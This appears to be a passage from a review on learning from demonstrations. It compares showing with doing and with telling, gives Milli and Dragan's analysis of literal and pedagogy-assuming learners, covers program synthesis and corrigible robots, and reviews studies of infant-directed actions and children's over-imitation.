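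The incentives strongly favoured teaching. With a strong jumper, an attempt to clear a red tile failed a quarter of the time and lost 2.5 points on average. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so the risk was worth taking if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. People whose pay doesn't depend on how well the learner does would have much less reason to take it.

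The researchers also estimated κ, the weight that a demonstrator gives to improving the learner's belief. In this task it averaged 5.7 in the showing group and 1.5 in the doing group. For the coloured tiles, the averages were 5.3 and 2.6.

Another 320 people watched the recordings, each seeing all 16 rounds from one demonstrator. Demonstrations from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. This time, telling viewers that the partner was trying to teach them did not affect their accuracy. Ho and colleagues point out that there were only two possible answers, compared with eight reward functions in the tile task, and that the viewers' interpretation may have had little to add to the demonstrations.

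### Showing compared with telling

A person could also just say which tiles are safe. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, compared demonstrations with chat messages in a game where a player had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles had positive values, squares had negative values and triangles were worth nothing. The colour of a circle or square determined how many points it added or subtracted.

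The learner saw the colours and shapes but not the values. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who knew the values either sent messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers also saw the learner's colours and shapes, and others saw only the values. Teacher and learner received the same bonus, based on the learner's score. After exclusions, the study had 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

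| Teaching method | What the teacher saw | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Values, colours and shapes | 100 |
| Chat | Values only | 59 |
| Demonstration | Values, colours and shapes | 98 |
| Demonstration | Values only | 105 |
| None; the player saw colours and shapes | – | 59 |
| None; the player saw the values | – | 168 |

Messages from teachers who could not see what the learner saw were no better than having no teacher. They wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round. Demonstrations worked about equally well in both conditions, because a learner can watch which shapes someone collects even if that person doesn't know what the shapes look like. But learners who watched demonstrations learned something imprecise, a preference for circles. Only learners whose chat partner could see the colours put enough weight on the most valuable combination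 of colour and shape.

More surprisingly, Sumers and colleagues found no clear sign that demonstrators used any special strategy for teaching. The demonstrators' scores did not count and were visible to the learner, so a demonstrator could have collected a single shape to show exactly what it was worth. Most instead played for the highest score, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of solo players who could see the values. The demonstrators knew that they had a learner and earned more if the learner did well, but they still gave what amounted to literal demonstrations.

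Time pressure may explain part of the contrast with the tile experiment, since eight seconds is little time to plan a lesson. People in the tile task were also told exactly which fact to convey, whereas those in the collecting game had to work out for themselves what the learner needed to know.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, varied how hard the lesson was. Shapes differed in colour, form and whether they were filled, and each was worth either +1 or −1. In the simplest condition, one feature determined the value. In a harder one, the shapes worth +1 might be the filled pink ones and the hollow blue ones, so neither colour nor filling alone predicted the value. After ten rounds, learners stated the value of all eight kinds of shape.

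Among the 208 pairs who finished, chat worked better overall, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. In the fitted statistical model, the estimated odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with demonstration for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence that they did so more than chat learners is weak (p = 0.045).

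In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the colours and other features from some teachers. This again made teaching by chat less effective but had little effect on demonstrations. Three quarters of all demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) earned the highest score available in the round. With the harder rule, demonstrators rated the game as easy, but their learners, who had to work out the rule, rated it as difficult.

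The 2020 paper suggests that people teaching a machine start by demonstrating the general behaviour, then give specific corrections in words. That seems sensible if the machine understands language and the teacher knows what it can perceive. If the teacher doesn't know this, demonstrations are safer, but the results give little reason to expect people to make them especially informative without help.

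### What could have caused the difference

In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, participants in the showing group knew what to convey, but nobody told them how. They came up with the detours, the variety and the risky jumps themselves, so people already have some skill at giving informative demonstrations. It is unknown how much of the change came from awareness alone, rather than from the bonus or the request to teach.

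Other work comes closer to isolating the effect of believing that someone is learning. *Toward the markerless and automatic analysis of kinematic features* describes a study by Trujillo and colleagues in which people performed 31 everyday actions, such as brushing their hair or folding paper. All believed someone was watching, but only some believed the watcher wanted to learn from them. Those who thought they were teaching moved their hands higher and broke their movements into more parts. When they mimed the actions without the objects, viewers used the height of the movements to judge whether the person was performing for someone else.

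*Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching* found that pianists exaggerated the particular technique they wanted to teach, rather than just playing more slowly or exaggerating everything. It is not yet known whether students learn more from this. In *Showing how*, Campisi, Slonimska and Özyürek (2026) studied 16 Italian and 16 Dutch adults and found that both groups used similar gestures when demonstrating for children, which suggests that such adjustments are not limited to one culture.

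None of these studies tested the effect of explicit advice on how to demonstrate. In their coffee-carrying experiment, Merker and colleagues asked participants to give "the most specific demonstration that you possibly can" and to focus on what the robot did not understand. But every participant got this advice, whichever kind of feedback the robot gave, so the experiment cannot show what effect the advice had.

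People may also teach a machine differently than they teach a human partner. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, people demonstrated actions to a robot. Their first demonstrations averaged 9.8 seconds when the way they moved mattered and 6.6 seconds when only the result mattered, though some of this difference probably comes from the actions themselves. Later demonstrations also changed with the robot's feedback, whereas teachers in the grid experiments received no feedback from their partners.

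*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) tested more elaborate feedback with people who used cards to teach an artificial learner. One version of the learner estimated what its teacher believed about its knowledge and pointed out where the teacher seemed mistaken. People teaching this version chose more informative cards, relative to the best card available at each step, and tended to finish in fewer actions, though their sessions were not significantly shorter. Everyone in the experiment was teaching, so it does not compare showing with doing, but it suggests that people choose better examples when they can find out what the learner has misunderstood.

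## Should the learner assume that it is being taught?

People act differently when they are asked to teach, which may be a reason for the learner to interpret their actions differently. If someone crosses a purple tile to show that it is safe, a learner that knows this can draw a stronger conclusion than one that thinks the person was just passing. Some early work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning suggested that the learner should take teaching into account, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* proposed robots that interpret people's actions as teaching. Milli and Dragan objected in 2019 that a designer often can't tell whether a person is teaching or just doing the task, and so has to ask which assumption does less harm when it is wrong.

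### Four pairs of people and learners

Milli and Dragan pair a literal or a pedagogical person with a literal or a pedagogy-assuming learner. The person and the learner share one payoff, which can be the reward the learner goes on to earn or the accuracy of what it infers. The payoffs always come in this order, from best to worst, although neighbours can tie:

1. pedagogical person, pedagogy-assuming learner
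2. pedagogical person, literal learner
3. literal person, literal learner
4. literal person, pedagogy-assuming learner

The proof needs two definitions. A learner is a best response to a person if no other learner would get a higher payoff with that person. A change in the person's behaviour is an improving response to a learner if the new behaviour does at least as well with that learner as the old one did. Write *U*(person, learner) for the payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogical or pedagogy-assuming. Then

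$$U(P, P) \ge U(P, L) \ge U(L, L) \ge U(L, P)$$

The first step holds because the pedagogy-assuming learner is the best response to a pedagogical person, so replacing it with a literal learner can't improve the result. The second holds because a literal learner does better with a person who teaches than with a literal person. The third holds for the same reason as the first, since the literal learner is the best response to a literal person.

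For the proof to hold, people don't have to teach well, as long as a literal learner does no worse with them than if they had simply done the task. But instructed teachers might fail to meet even this condition. The cook who washes clean hands a second time, to be understood, may leave a literal learner worse off than a cook who just makes dinner. In that case the proof's second step fails, and nothing guarantees that a literal learner does better with teaching than a pedagogy-assuming learner does without it.

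### The grass and the pavement in numbers

The walker example shows how large the differences can be. When the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time and a pedagogical person always does. The learner again starts at even odds. Its error is the squared difference between the probability it assigns to the grass being allowed and the truth, which is 1 if the grass is allowed and 0 if it isn't.

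Both learners are right when they see someone on the grass, so all the errors come from walks on the pavement. After seeing a walk on the pavement, the literal learner gives the grass a one-third chance of being allowed, so its error is 1/9 if the grass is forbidden and 4/9 if it is allowed. The pedagogy-assuming learner rules the grass out, so its error is 0 if the grass is forbidden and 1 if it is allowed. A literal person who is allowed on the grass takes the pavement only half the time, which halves each learner's average error when the grass is allowed.

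| Person | Learner | Average error if allowed | Average error if forbidden | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | Pedagogy-assuming | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0 | 1/9 | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogy-assuming | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Getting the person to teach cuts a literal learner's error from 0.167 to 0.056. Having the learner assume that it is being taught removes the remaining 0.056, but adds 0.083 when the person is only walking. The pedagogy-assuming learner therefore has the lower average error only if more than 60% of people teach. The theorem doesn't give this threshold. A designer who knows that nearly everyone is teaching should still have the learner assume it.

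The two learners differ here only in their confidence. If they only had to choose the more likely answer, both would choose "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement. Both would be right 75% of the time with literal people and every time with pedagogical ones. The false certainty causes harm later, when a learner that is already certain no longer looks for evidence that the grass is allowed.

### Recordings of real teachers

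Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on the recordings from the tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each learner had to pick the true reward function from eight candidates. The learner that assumed it was being taught used the planning model in which a teacher balances earning points against shaping the observer's belief, with settings that earlier work had chosen to match these demonstrations.

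Consistent with the theorem, the pedagogy-assuming learner was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal learner was with people who were showing it. Unexpectedly, the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogy-assuming learner with people who were showing the task. This difference could easily be chance, but assuming that people were teaching brought no measurable benefit even when they had been told to teach. The pedagogy-assuming learner was more accurate when simulated teachers followed the model exactly, so the problem was how real people differed from the model.

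Perhaps some of those people were not teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogical model better described only 70.0% of those showing it. Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% followed the pedagogical model and the rest followed the literal one. The pedagogy-assuming learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

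Another model mixes the two within each person, who at every move follows the pedagogical model with probability α and the literal one otherwise. An α of 0.5 fitted the showing group best. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, probably because a single move with almost no probability under a pure model ruins that model's fit to the whole path. When everyone in the simulation had an α of 0.5, the learner that assumed it was being taught was 97% accurate. When each simulated person had the α that best fitted a real participant, accuracy fell to 90%, so the variation between people lowered accuracy more than the mixture itself did.

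This accounts for only part of the problem. At 90%, the pedagogy-assuming learner would still have beaten the literal one, but it did not with the real recordings. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures harm the literal learner less. *What Do You Think I Think?*, a later paper, suggests one possibility. Its artificial learner allows for teachers who favour examples that resemble the rule they have in mind and neglect those that would rule out competing rules. A learner that expects ideal teaching would infer too much from the missing examples.

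The reanalysis shows that instructing people to teach doesn't guarantee that a learner will do better by assuming it is being taught. It used only one small data set and one model of teaching, so it doesn't establish that literal learners generally do better with real teachers.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogy-assuming learner by giving it a more accurate human model, the mixture, but it did no better. They then constructed an example in which a model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring what people want.

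In the example, people have one of two reward functions, A or B, and show one of three behaviours. There are nine recordings, three from people with A and six from people with B. The two models are the same for A but differ for B.

| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings from people with A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recordings from people with B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, probabilities under A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
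| First model, probabilities under B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, probabilities under B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the recorded frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine recordings four times as probable as the second model does. But only behaviour 2 leaves any doubt about the reward function, since behaviour 1 always means A and behaviour 3 always means B. If the learner starts at even odds, the first model gives A and B equal probability after behaviour 2. The probability of getting all three such recordings right is then (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second model gives B a probability of 2/3, which is right for two of the three recordings, so the corresponding figure is 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, but only two of the recordings are of this kind.)

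The second model leads to better inferences because its error offsets another one. The learner assumes that A and B are equally common, but B is twice as common in the recordings. If the learner used the correct frequencies, the first model would be better for inference too. So a more accurate model of the human is sure to help only if the learner's other assumptions are also right.

The two aims can also diverge because a prediction score counts every detail of behaviour, while inference depends only on details that differ between reward functions. A model could predict people's paths much better by capturing a habit they all share, such as turning left first, without helping the learner work out which tiles are safe.

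Milli and Dragan suggested fitting models directly for accurate inference, though they expected this to be difficult. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) take a related approach without an explicit model of the human. They use recordings with known true rewards to train a neural network to infer rewards directly from recordings. They prove that, under standard assumptions and given enough data, no other method would do better with the same recordings. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the network inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

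Such a network could in principle learn what exaggerations and gestures mean without anyone writing down a theory of teaching. But the training recordings must show the same kind of behaviour the network will see in use, so a company using this method has to give people the same instructions in both settings. If the network learns from people who were told to teach and is then used on people who are just doing their work, it can misinterpret them much as a learner that assumes it is being taught would.

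### Artificial teachers with matched learners

Simulations without people have given more encouraging results. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) used two simulated robots that could arrange three coloured blocks in 35 ways. Suppose the green and red blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants to show that blue belongs next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block to the other two, the learner can't tell whether it was meant to be near green or red. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear.

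The researchers gave the pedagogical teacher an extra reward during practice whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements. In situations where two goals were easy to confuse, 9% of its demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64% for a teacher without this reward. Each score below is the learner's accuracy at inferring goals multiplied by its success rate at reaching them.

| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
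|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner more than tripled the literal learner's score, even with an ordinary teacher. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, because their theorem doesn't apply to this experiment. The paper uses "pragmatic" differently from Milli and Dragan. Its pragmatic learner doesn't assume that the teacher is teaching. It earns a reward for making its own goals recognisable from its movements, which also helps it recognise the teacher's goals. The literal learner also isn't a best response to the ordinary teacher, because it interprets a demonstration by comparing it with what it would have done itself, and early in training it can't yet do the task.

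A smaller simulation comes closer to testing a learner that assumes it is being taught. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022), a tutor draws two balls from a bucket where purple is the most common color. If the tutor keeps avoiding purple, the learner concludes that purple balls are irrelevant to the goal. A learner that reasoned this way did better with a pedagogical tutor, and this pairing performed best.

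These machines had advantages that a person and a robot usually lack. In the block experiment, both sides worked from the same list of goals, received the same kind of information about the blocks and could make the same movements. The teacher told the learner whether each guess about the goal was right, and the learner trained only on demonstrations it had interpreted correctly. The teacher had also practised the same kind of inference the learner would later perform. Even the smallest condition in the table used 3,500 demonstrations, 100 for each of 35 goals. People in the tile experiment got no feedback from their partners and had to rely on their own idea of what an observer would notice.

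### When people act only to communicate

The best evidence for pedagogy-assuming learners with real people comes from program synthesis, in which a computer works out a short program from a user's examples. Suppose a user wants a pattern that describes a set of strings, and gives the example 01. This fits both "zeros followed by exactly one 1" and "zeros followed by any number of 1s". In a small case with four possible patterns, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, show that a literal learner gives each of these two a probability of 50%. A pedagogy-assuming learner gives the first pattern 74%, because someone who wanted the second could have given 00, which fits none of the other three patterns.

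In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) asked 48 people to get two on-screen robots to recreate patterns on a grid. One robot assumed that it was being taught, and the other interpreted the symbols literally. Participants placed one symbol at a time, and the robot displayed its current guess after each one. They needed an average of 2.8 fewer symbols with the robot that assumed it was being taught, and 77% of them found it easier. With that robot they could mark only the corners of a shape, while with the literal one they also had to mark blank squares around the shape to show where it ended.

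Participants saw the guesses, so they could adapt to whichever robot they had. The 2024 study avoided this by replaying recorded examples to the other kind of learner. One set of recordings came from the grid patterns and the other from *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), in which people gave strings to show what pattern they wanted.

| People gave the examples to | Task | Literal learner succeeds | Pedagogy-assuming learner succeeds |
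|---|---|---|---|
| A literal learner | Grid patterns | 63.78% | 74.80% |
| A literal learner | String patterns | 28.33% | 88.33% |
| A pedagogy-assuming learner | Grid patterns | 15.46% | 91.75% |
| A pedagogy-assuming learner | String patterns | 13.33% | 81.67% |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence for assuming pedagogy, because the pedagogy-assuming learner did better even with examples that people had chosen while watching a literal learner's mistakes. The last two rows exaggerate the literal learner's weakness. A session ended as soon as the pedagogy-assuming learner succeeded, so the literal learner often had only a few examples.

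In these tasks, assuming no teaching is worse, the opposite of what Milli and Dragan found with the tiles. One likely reason is that people enter an example such as 01 only to tell the computer something, whereas someone who takes the pavement may just be going home. A mistaken assumption also does less damage here, because both learners discard every program that doesn't fit the examples, and the assumption of teaching affects only how they rank the rest. In the tile task, the assumption changes what the learner concludes from every step.

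A designer can ask whether a person might plausibly have acted the same way without meaning to tell the learner anything. For recordings of ordinary housework, the answer is usually yes, so a literal learner is the safer default. When people make up examples for the learner's benefit, the assumption that they are teaching is much better supported.

### A learner that people can steer

A newer argument for assuming that people teach is about control. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a person may be unable to correct a literal robot's mistaken expectations in time. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot will each place one more. The person wants either both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

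Suppose the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 20%, and the person wants that shape. The person puts a block at the side. The literal robot expects someone who wants the second shape to do this half the time, so its belief in the first shape rises only to a third, and it puts its own block on top, which spoils the shape. The person would also have spoiled it by starting with a block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The robot can't remove it by assuming that the person is more rational, because a perfectly rational person who wants the second shape might also start at the side.

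A robot that assumes it is being taught infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have put their block on top, because that would show even a literal robot what to do next. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, regardless of its prior beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such robots respond more readily to people's actions whether or not the robots' model of people is accurate, and that this answers the worry about wrong assumptions.

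That is only a partial answer. Suppose people really do want the first shape 20% of the time. People who choose their block in order to be understood always get the right shape from the pedagogy-assuming robot, and get it 80% of the time from the literal one. But literal people, who aren't thinking about the robot, put their block at the side half the time when they want the second shape, and the pedagogy-assuming robot then builds the wrong one. They get what they want from it only 60% of the time, compared with 80% from the literal robot. The order is again the one Milli and Dragan proved, with the two pairings that include the literal robot tied at 80%.

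The robot that assumes it is being taught gives people a convention they can use, in which a block at the side means one shape and a block on top means the other. People who know it can always get what they want, so a designer who chooses this robot should explain the convention to its users. The researchers tested their method in simulation, without human participants. Their proof covers only tasks in which people can signal any goal without giving up some of its value.

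### Telling teachers what the learner knows

Milli and Dragan suggested that designers help people to teach, perhaps by building simpler robots that are easier to understand. Another way is to have the learner report what it already knows. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) let the teacher choose two behaviours and say which is better. As in other machine teaching, the teacher knows the answer, and so can choose a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, while a learner that picks the pair itself can expect to rule out at most about half. In simulation, a teacher who knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds.

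This advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because they used some rounds to teach things the learner already knew. To address this, the researchers had the learner tell the current teacher a comparison it had already learned, chosen to correct as many of the teacher's mistaken beliefs about the learner as possible. In an experiment, 101 people each alternated with a simulated second teacher. The learner finished closer to the true reward function when it gave these corrections than when it said nothing or only summarised its beliefs. In the participants' own rounds, the corrections led to better teaching than saying nothing, but not better teaching than the summaries. Most of the benefit for human teachers may therefore come from being told anything useful about what the learner knows.

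The learner in this system takes each comparison at face value. If someone picks a pair carelessly, the comparison is still true, and the learner only learns more slowly. Better teaching speeds up learning without requiring the learner to assume that the teaching is good.

### What is allowed and what people like

Even if everyone follows the instruction to teach, it can remove information that the learner needs. Suppose the grass is allowed, but a particular person likes the pavement better and takes it nine times in ten. With β equal to 1, the noisy-rationality formula makes the ratio of the two probabilities equal to *e* raised to the difference in reward. A literal learner that sees enough walks therefore estimates the difference as

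$$r(\text{pavement}) - r(\text{grass}) = \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

Now someone tells the same person to show every allowed surface equally. The person uses each surface half the time, so the learner estimates the difference as ln 1, which is 0, and the person looks indifferent. A robot that uses this estimate in the same formula will cross the grass on half of its walks, while the person, without the instruction, would cross it on a tenth of theirs.

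The instruction makes it clearer what is allowed. Without it, there is a 59% chance that five walks include no grass, which would leave the learner unsure whether the grass is forbidden. With it, the chance is 3%. But the instruction also hides how much the person likes each surface. A stronger instruction can even reverse the apparent preference. If the person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed, as the pedagogical walker does, a literal learner will conclude that the person much prefers grass to pavement.

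A learner that accounts for the instruction can avoid that false conclusion, but it can't recover the preference, because someone who strongly prefers the pavement and someone who doesn't care will produce the same recordings if both follow the instruction exactly. To learn both things, the learner also needs recordings of ordinary walks, with each recording labeled by the instruction that applied to it.

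The experiments with coloured tiles could not have revealed this loss, because safe colours and white tiles were worth the same, and participants had no preference between permitted tiles to convey. Most household tasks can be done in several acceptable ways, and people care which one a robot uses.

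## Studies of parents and children: exaggeration and over-imitation

Designers can choose what an algorithm assumes about its teacher, but not what a young child assumes. Developmental psychologists have measured how adults change their actions when they show things to infants, and have tested what children conclude when they believe someone is teaching them.

### How adults show things to infants

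In the founding study, Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002) asked 51 mothers to demonstrate five unfamiliar objects to their own infant or to another adult. According to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, the mothers who demonstrated to infants came closer and showed more enthusiasm than those who demonstrated to adults. They also made larger, simpler and more repetitive movements. The researchers called this style motionese, after motherese, the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. Both groups were demonstrating, so the difference came from who was watching. No one told the mothers how to demonstrate or paid them for what the infant learned.

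According to *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration*, parents showing actions to infants also change the speed of their movements, how many times they exchange a toy with the infant, and how long they spend showing an action's effect. Infants aged 6 to 8 months and 11 to 13 months preferred watching actions performed for infants to the same actions performed for adults.

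The paper's own experiment suggests that the size of a movement may matter less than how surprising it is. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 15-month-olds as they watched movements that were normal in size, consistently large, or varied in size. A signal associated with attention was strongest when the size varied, and infants with stronger responses to this variation were more likely to perform the action successfully. By contrast, the imitation-learning robots in the study by Sun and colleagues learned best when the demonstrations were all alike, so variation that holds an infant's attention may make a demonstration worse for such a robot.

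Parents also speak while they demonstrate. *Infant-directed speech facilitates action learning* (2020) found that how mothers spoke predicted how well infants learned an action, even after accounting for how the mothers moved. The researchers think that speech directs infants' attention to the action and keeps it there. A robot that learns only from recorded movements doesn't get this help.

Long-tailed macaques, monkeys that sometimes clean their teeth with strands of hair, show a similar pattern. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* reports that mothers paused more, repeated the action more often and had longer bouts of cleaning when their infants were present. The mothers may have been teaching, but infants within arm's reach may also have just interrupted them.

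### The natural pedagogy proposal

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed, in their theory of natural pedagogy, that infants are prepared to learn from this kind of behaviour. An adult makes eye contact, says the infant's name and looks back and forth between the infant and an object. These ostensive cues signal that what follows is for the infant's benefit. Csibra and Gergely argue that the cues engage special learning mechanisms, so that infants learn the demonstrated material better and apply it more readily in new situations.

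A simpler explanation is that eye contact, lively speech and unexpected movements hold an infant's attention, and that infants learn more from what they attend to. The experiments on movement and speech fit this explanation as well as they fit natural pedagogy. The two explanations are easier to tell apart in older children, because experimenters can vary what a child knows about the demonstrator while keeping the demonstration the same.

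### The puzzle box

Children who trust a demonstrator can learn unnecessary actions along with the useful ones. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. An adult removed a bolt from the top of a box and poked a stick into the hole underneath. The adult then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The hole at the top led only to a barrier, so the first half of the demonstration was useless. The barrier was visible in a transparent version of the box but hidden in an opaque one.

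The researchers counted how often each chimpanzee or child put the stick into the useless hole, as a share of all the times they inserted it. These are the medians:

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees mostly stopped using the top hole once they could see that it led nowhere. Those that started with the clear box still ignored the hole when they moved to the opaque one. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, so they probably understood why the hole was useless. The children used the hole whether or not they could see inside the box.

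Horner and Whiten tried to remove any pressure to copy. Children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the adult told each child to do whatever was necessary to get the reward, then left the room. Later studies also found no over-imitation in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*.

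Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the behaviour and tried hard to prevent it. They first trained 63 three- to five-year-olds to spot useless steps. For example, an adult tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and the researchers praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. The adult then included a useless step while taking a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent container.

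Children who watched the adult performed the useless step far more often than children who opened the containers without a demonstration. Their odds of doing so were 147 times as high for one container, 22 times as high for another and 5 times as high for a third. If 10% of children performed the step without a demonstration, these ratios would mean that 94%, 71% and 36% did so after watching the adult. Children who had done best in training were just as likely to copy the step as the others.

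Lyons and colleagues then told the children that the study was over. An apparently worried adult asked each child to check quickly whether the turtles were back in their containers. The children still performed the useless steps about as often as before on two of the containers, and less often on the third. In another experiment, with 29 children, the adult warned them beforehand not to do "anything silly and extra". The warning did not measurably reduce copying, though the groups were small enough that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

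The children did not copy everything. In one useless step, some of them saw the adult turn a basket using an awkwardly placed handle. Of those who also turned the basket, 78% found an easier way to do it. They had apparently learned that the basket had to turn, but not that they had to turn it the adult's way.

### Why children copy useless steps

Lyons and colleagues explain over-imitation as a mistaken causal belief. Children often can't see how an object works, so they assume that whatever an adult does to it on purpose is necessary. To test this, the researchers built a container in two halves, with the useless step on one half and the useful step on the other. When a connector joined the halves, the odds that a child would copy the useless step were about five times as high as when there was a gap between them. This suggests that children copy a step only if they can believe it affects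 the result, since a child who copied for fun or to please the adult would have had no reason to care about the gap.

However, older children also copy steps that they don't think make sense. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, children rated how sensible each demonstrated step was. They were more likely to copy steps they rated as irrational than steps they rated as rational, which a mistaken belief about the mechanism can't explain.

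Children may instead see the useless step as part of how people do things, like clinking glasses before drinking. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children protested when a puppet left out the useless step. Children who copied the step only to get a reward would have no reason to protest, so the finding suggests that they saw it as a rule that others should follow too.

*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes a third explanation, affiliation, in which children copy because they want to be like the demonstrator and belong to the same group. The evidence for this is weaker in the youngest children. *I wanna be like you* (2025) found over-imitation in infants but no link between it and a preference for their own group. The dual-process study also found that children copied friendly and unfriendly demonstrators equally at first, and favoured the friendly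 ones only after learning there was more than one way to do the task.

Over-imitation also occurs without an audience or a lesson. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A helper posing as a visitor opened it with several useless steps while real visitors approached. Most of the children and most of the adults who then tried the box copied every useless step. The visitors had received no ostensive cues and did not know that they were in an experiment.

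In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies and concluded that several of these processes contribute, depending on the situation. They also warned that children may copy more in laboratories than elsewhere, because they may want to do well there and have no reason to hurry. The explanations differ in what a child would learn from the cook who washes clean hands a second time. The child might conclude that one wash does not remove the contamination, that good cooks always wash twice, or only that washing twice pleases this cook.

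### What children infer from a teacher's choices

Children copy more completely when the demonstrator seems to know what is necessary. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children’s imitation of causal action sequences*, showed preschoolers a toy that sometimes played music. An adult performed five different three-action sequences on it. The three that made it play music all ended with the same two actions, such as pulling the toy and then shaking it. The first action differed each time, so it was probably unnecessary, but the children never saw the last two actions performed alone.

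In one version, the adult claimed not to know how the toy worked and tried things out. In the other, the adult said, "I'm going to show you how it works," and performed the same sequences. Each version had 27 children.

| What the child did first | Adult who didn't know | Adult who taught |
|---|---|---|
| A full sequence that had worked | 10 | 14 |
| Only the last two actions | 7 | 0 |
| Something else | 10 | 13 |

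The main effect of teaching was that no child tried the shortcut. Buchsbaum and colleagues argue that the children's inference was reasonable. A teacher who knew that two actions were enough could have shown just those two, so a teacher who always performs three probably thinks that all three are necessary. The comparison is somewhat weaker because the two groups came from separate experiments and the children were not randomly assigned to them. Other primates may not reason this way. In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues compared 39 children with 21 capuchin monkeys and found that only the children combined social and physical information when deciding what to copy.

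The same trust can lead children to infer something from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, built a toy with four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked when pulled, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. Before each of 85 preschoolers played with it, an adult demonstrated the squeak as a teacher, did so but then broke off to attend to something else, appeared to discover the squeak by accident, or demonstrated nothing.

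| Introduction | Average time playing | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 119 s | 68% | 0.72 |
| Teacher who broke off | 180 s | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 s | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | – | 1.15 |

Children who had an uninterrupted lesson discovered the least, even though the adult encouraged every child to find out how the toy worked. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with the kind of model Shafto used earlier to explain teaching. A helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them, so the child concludes that there are none.

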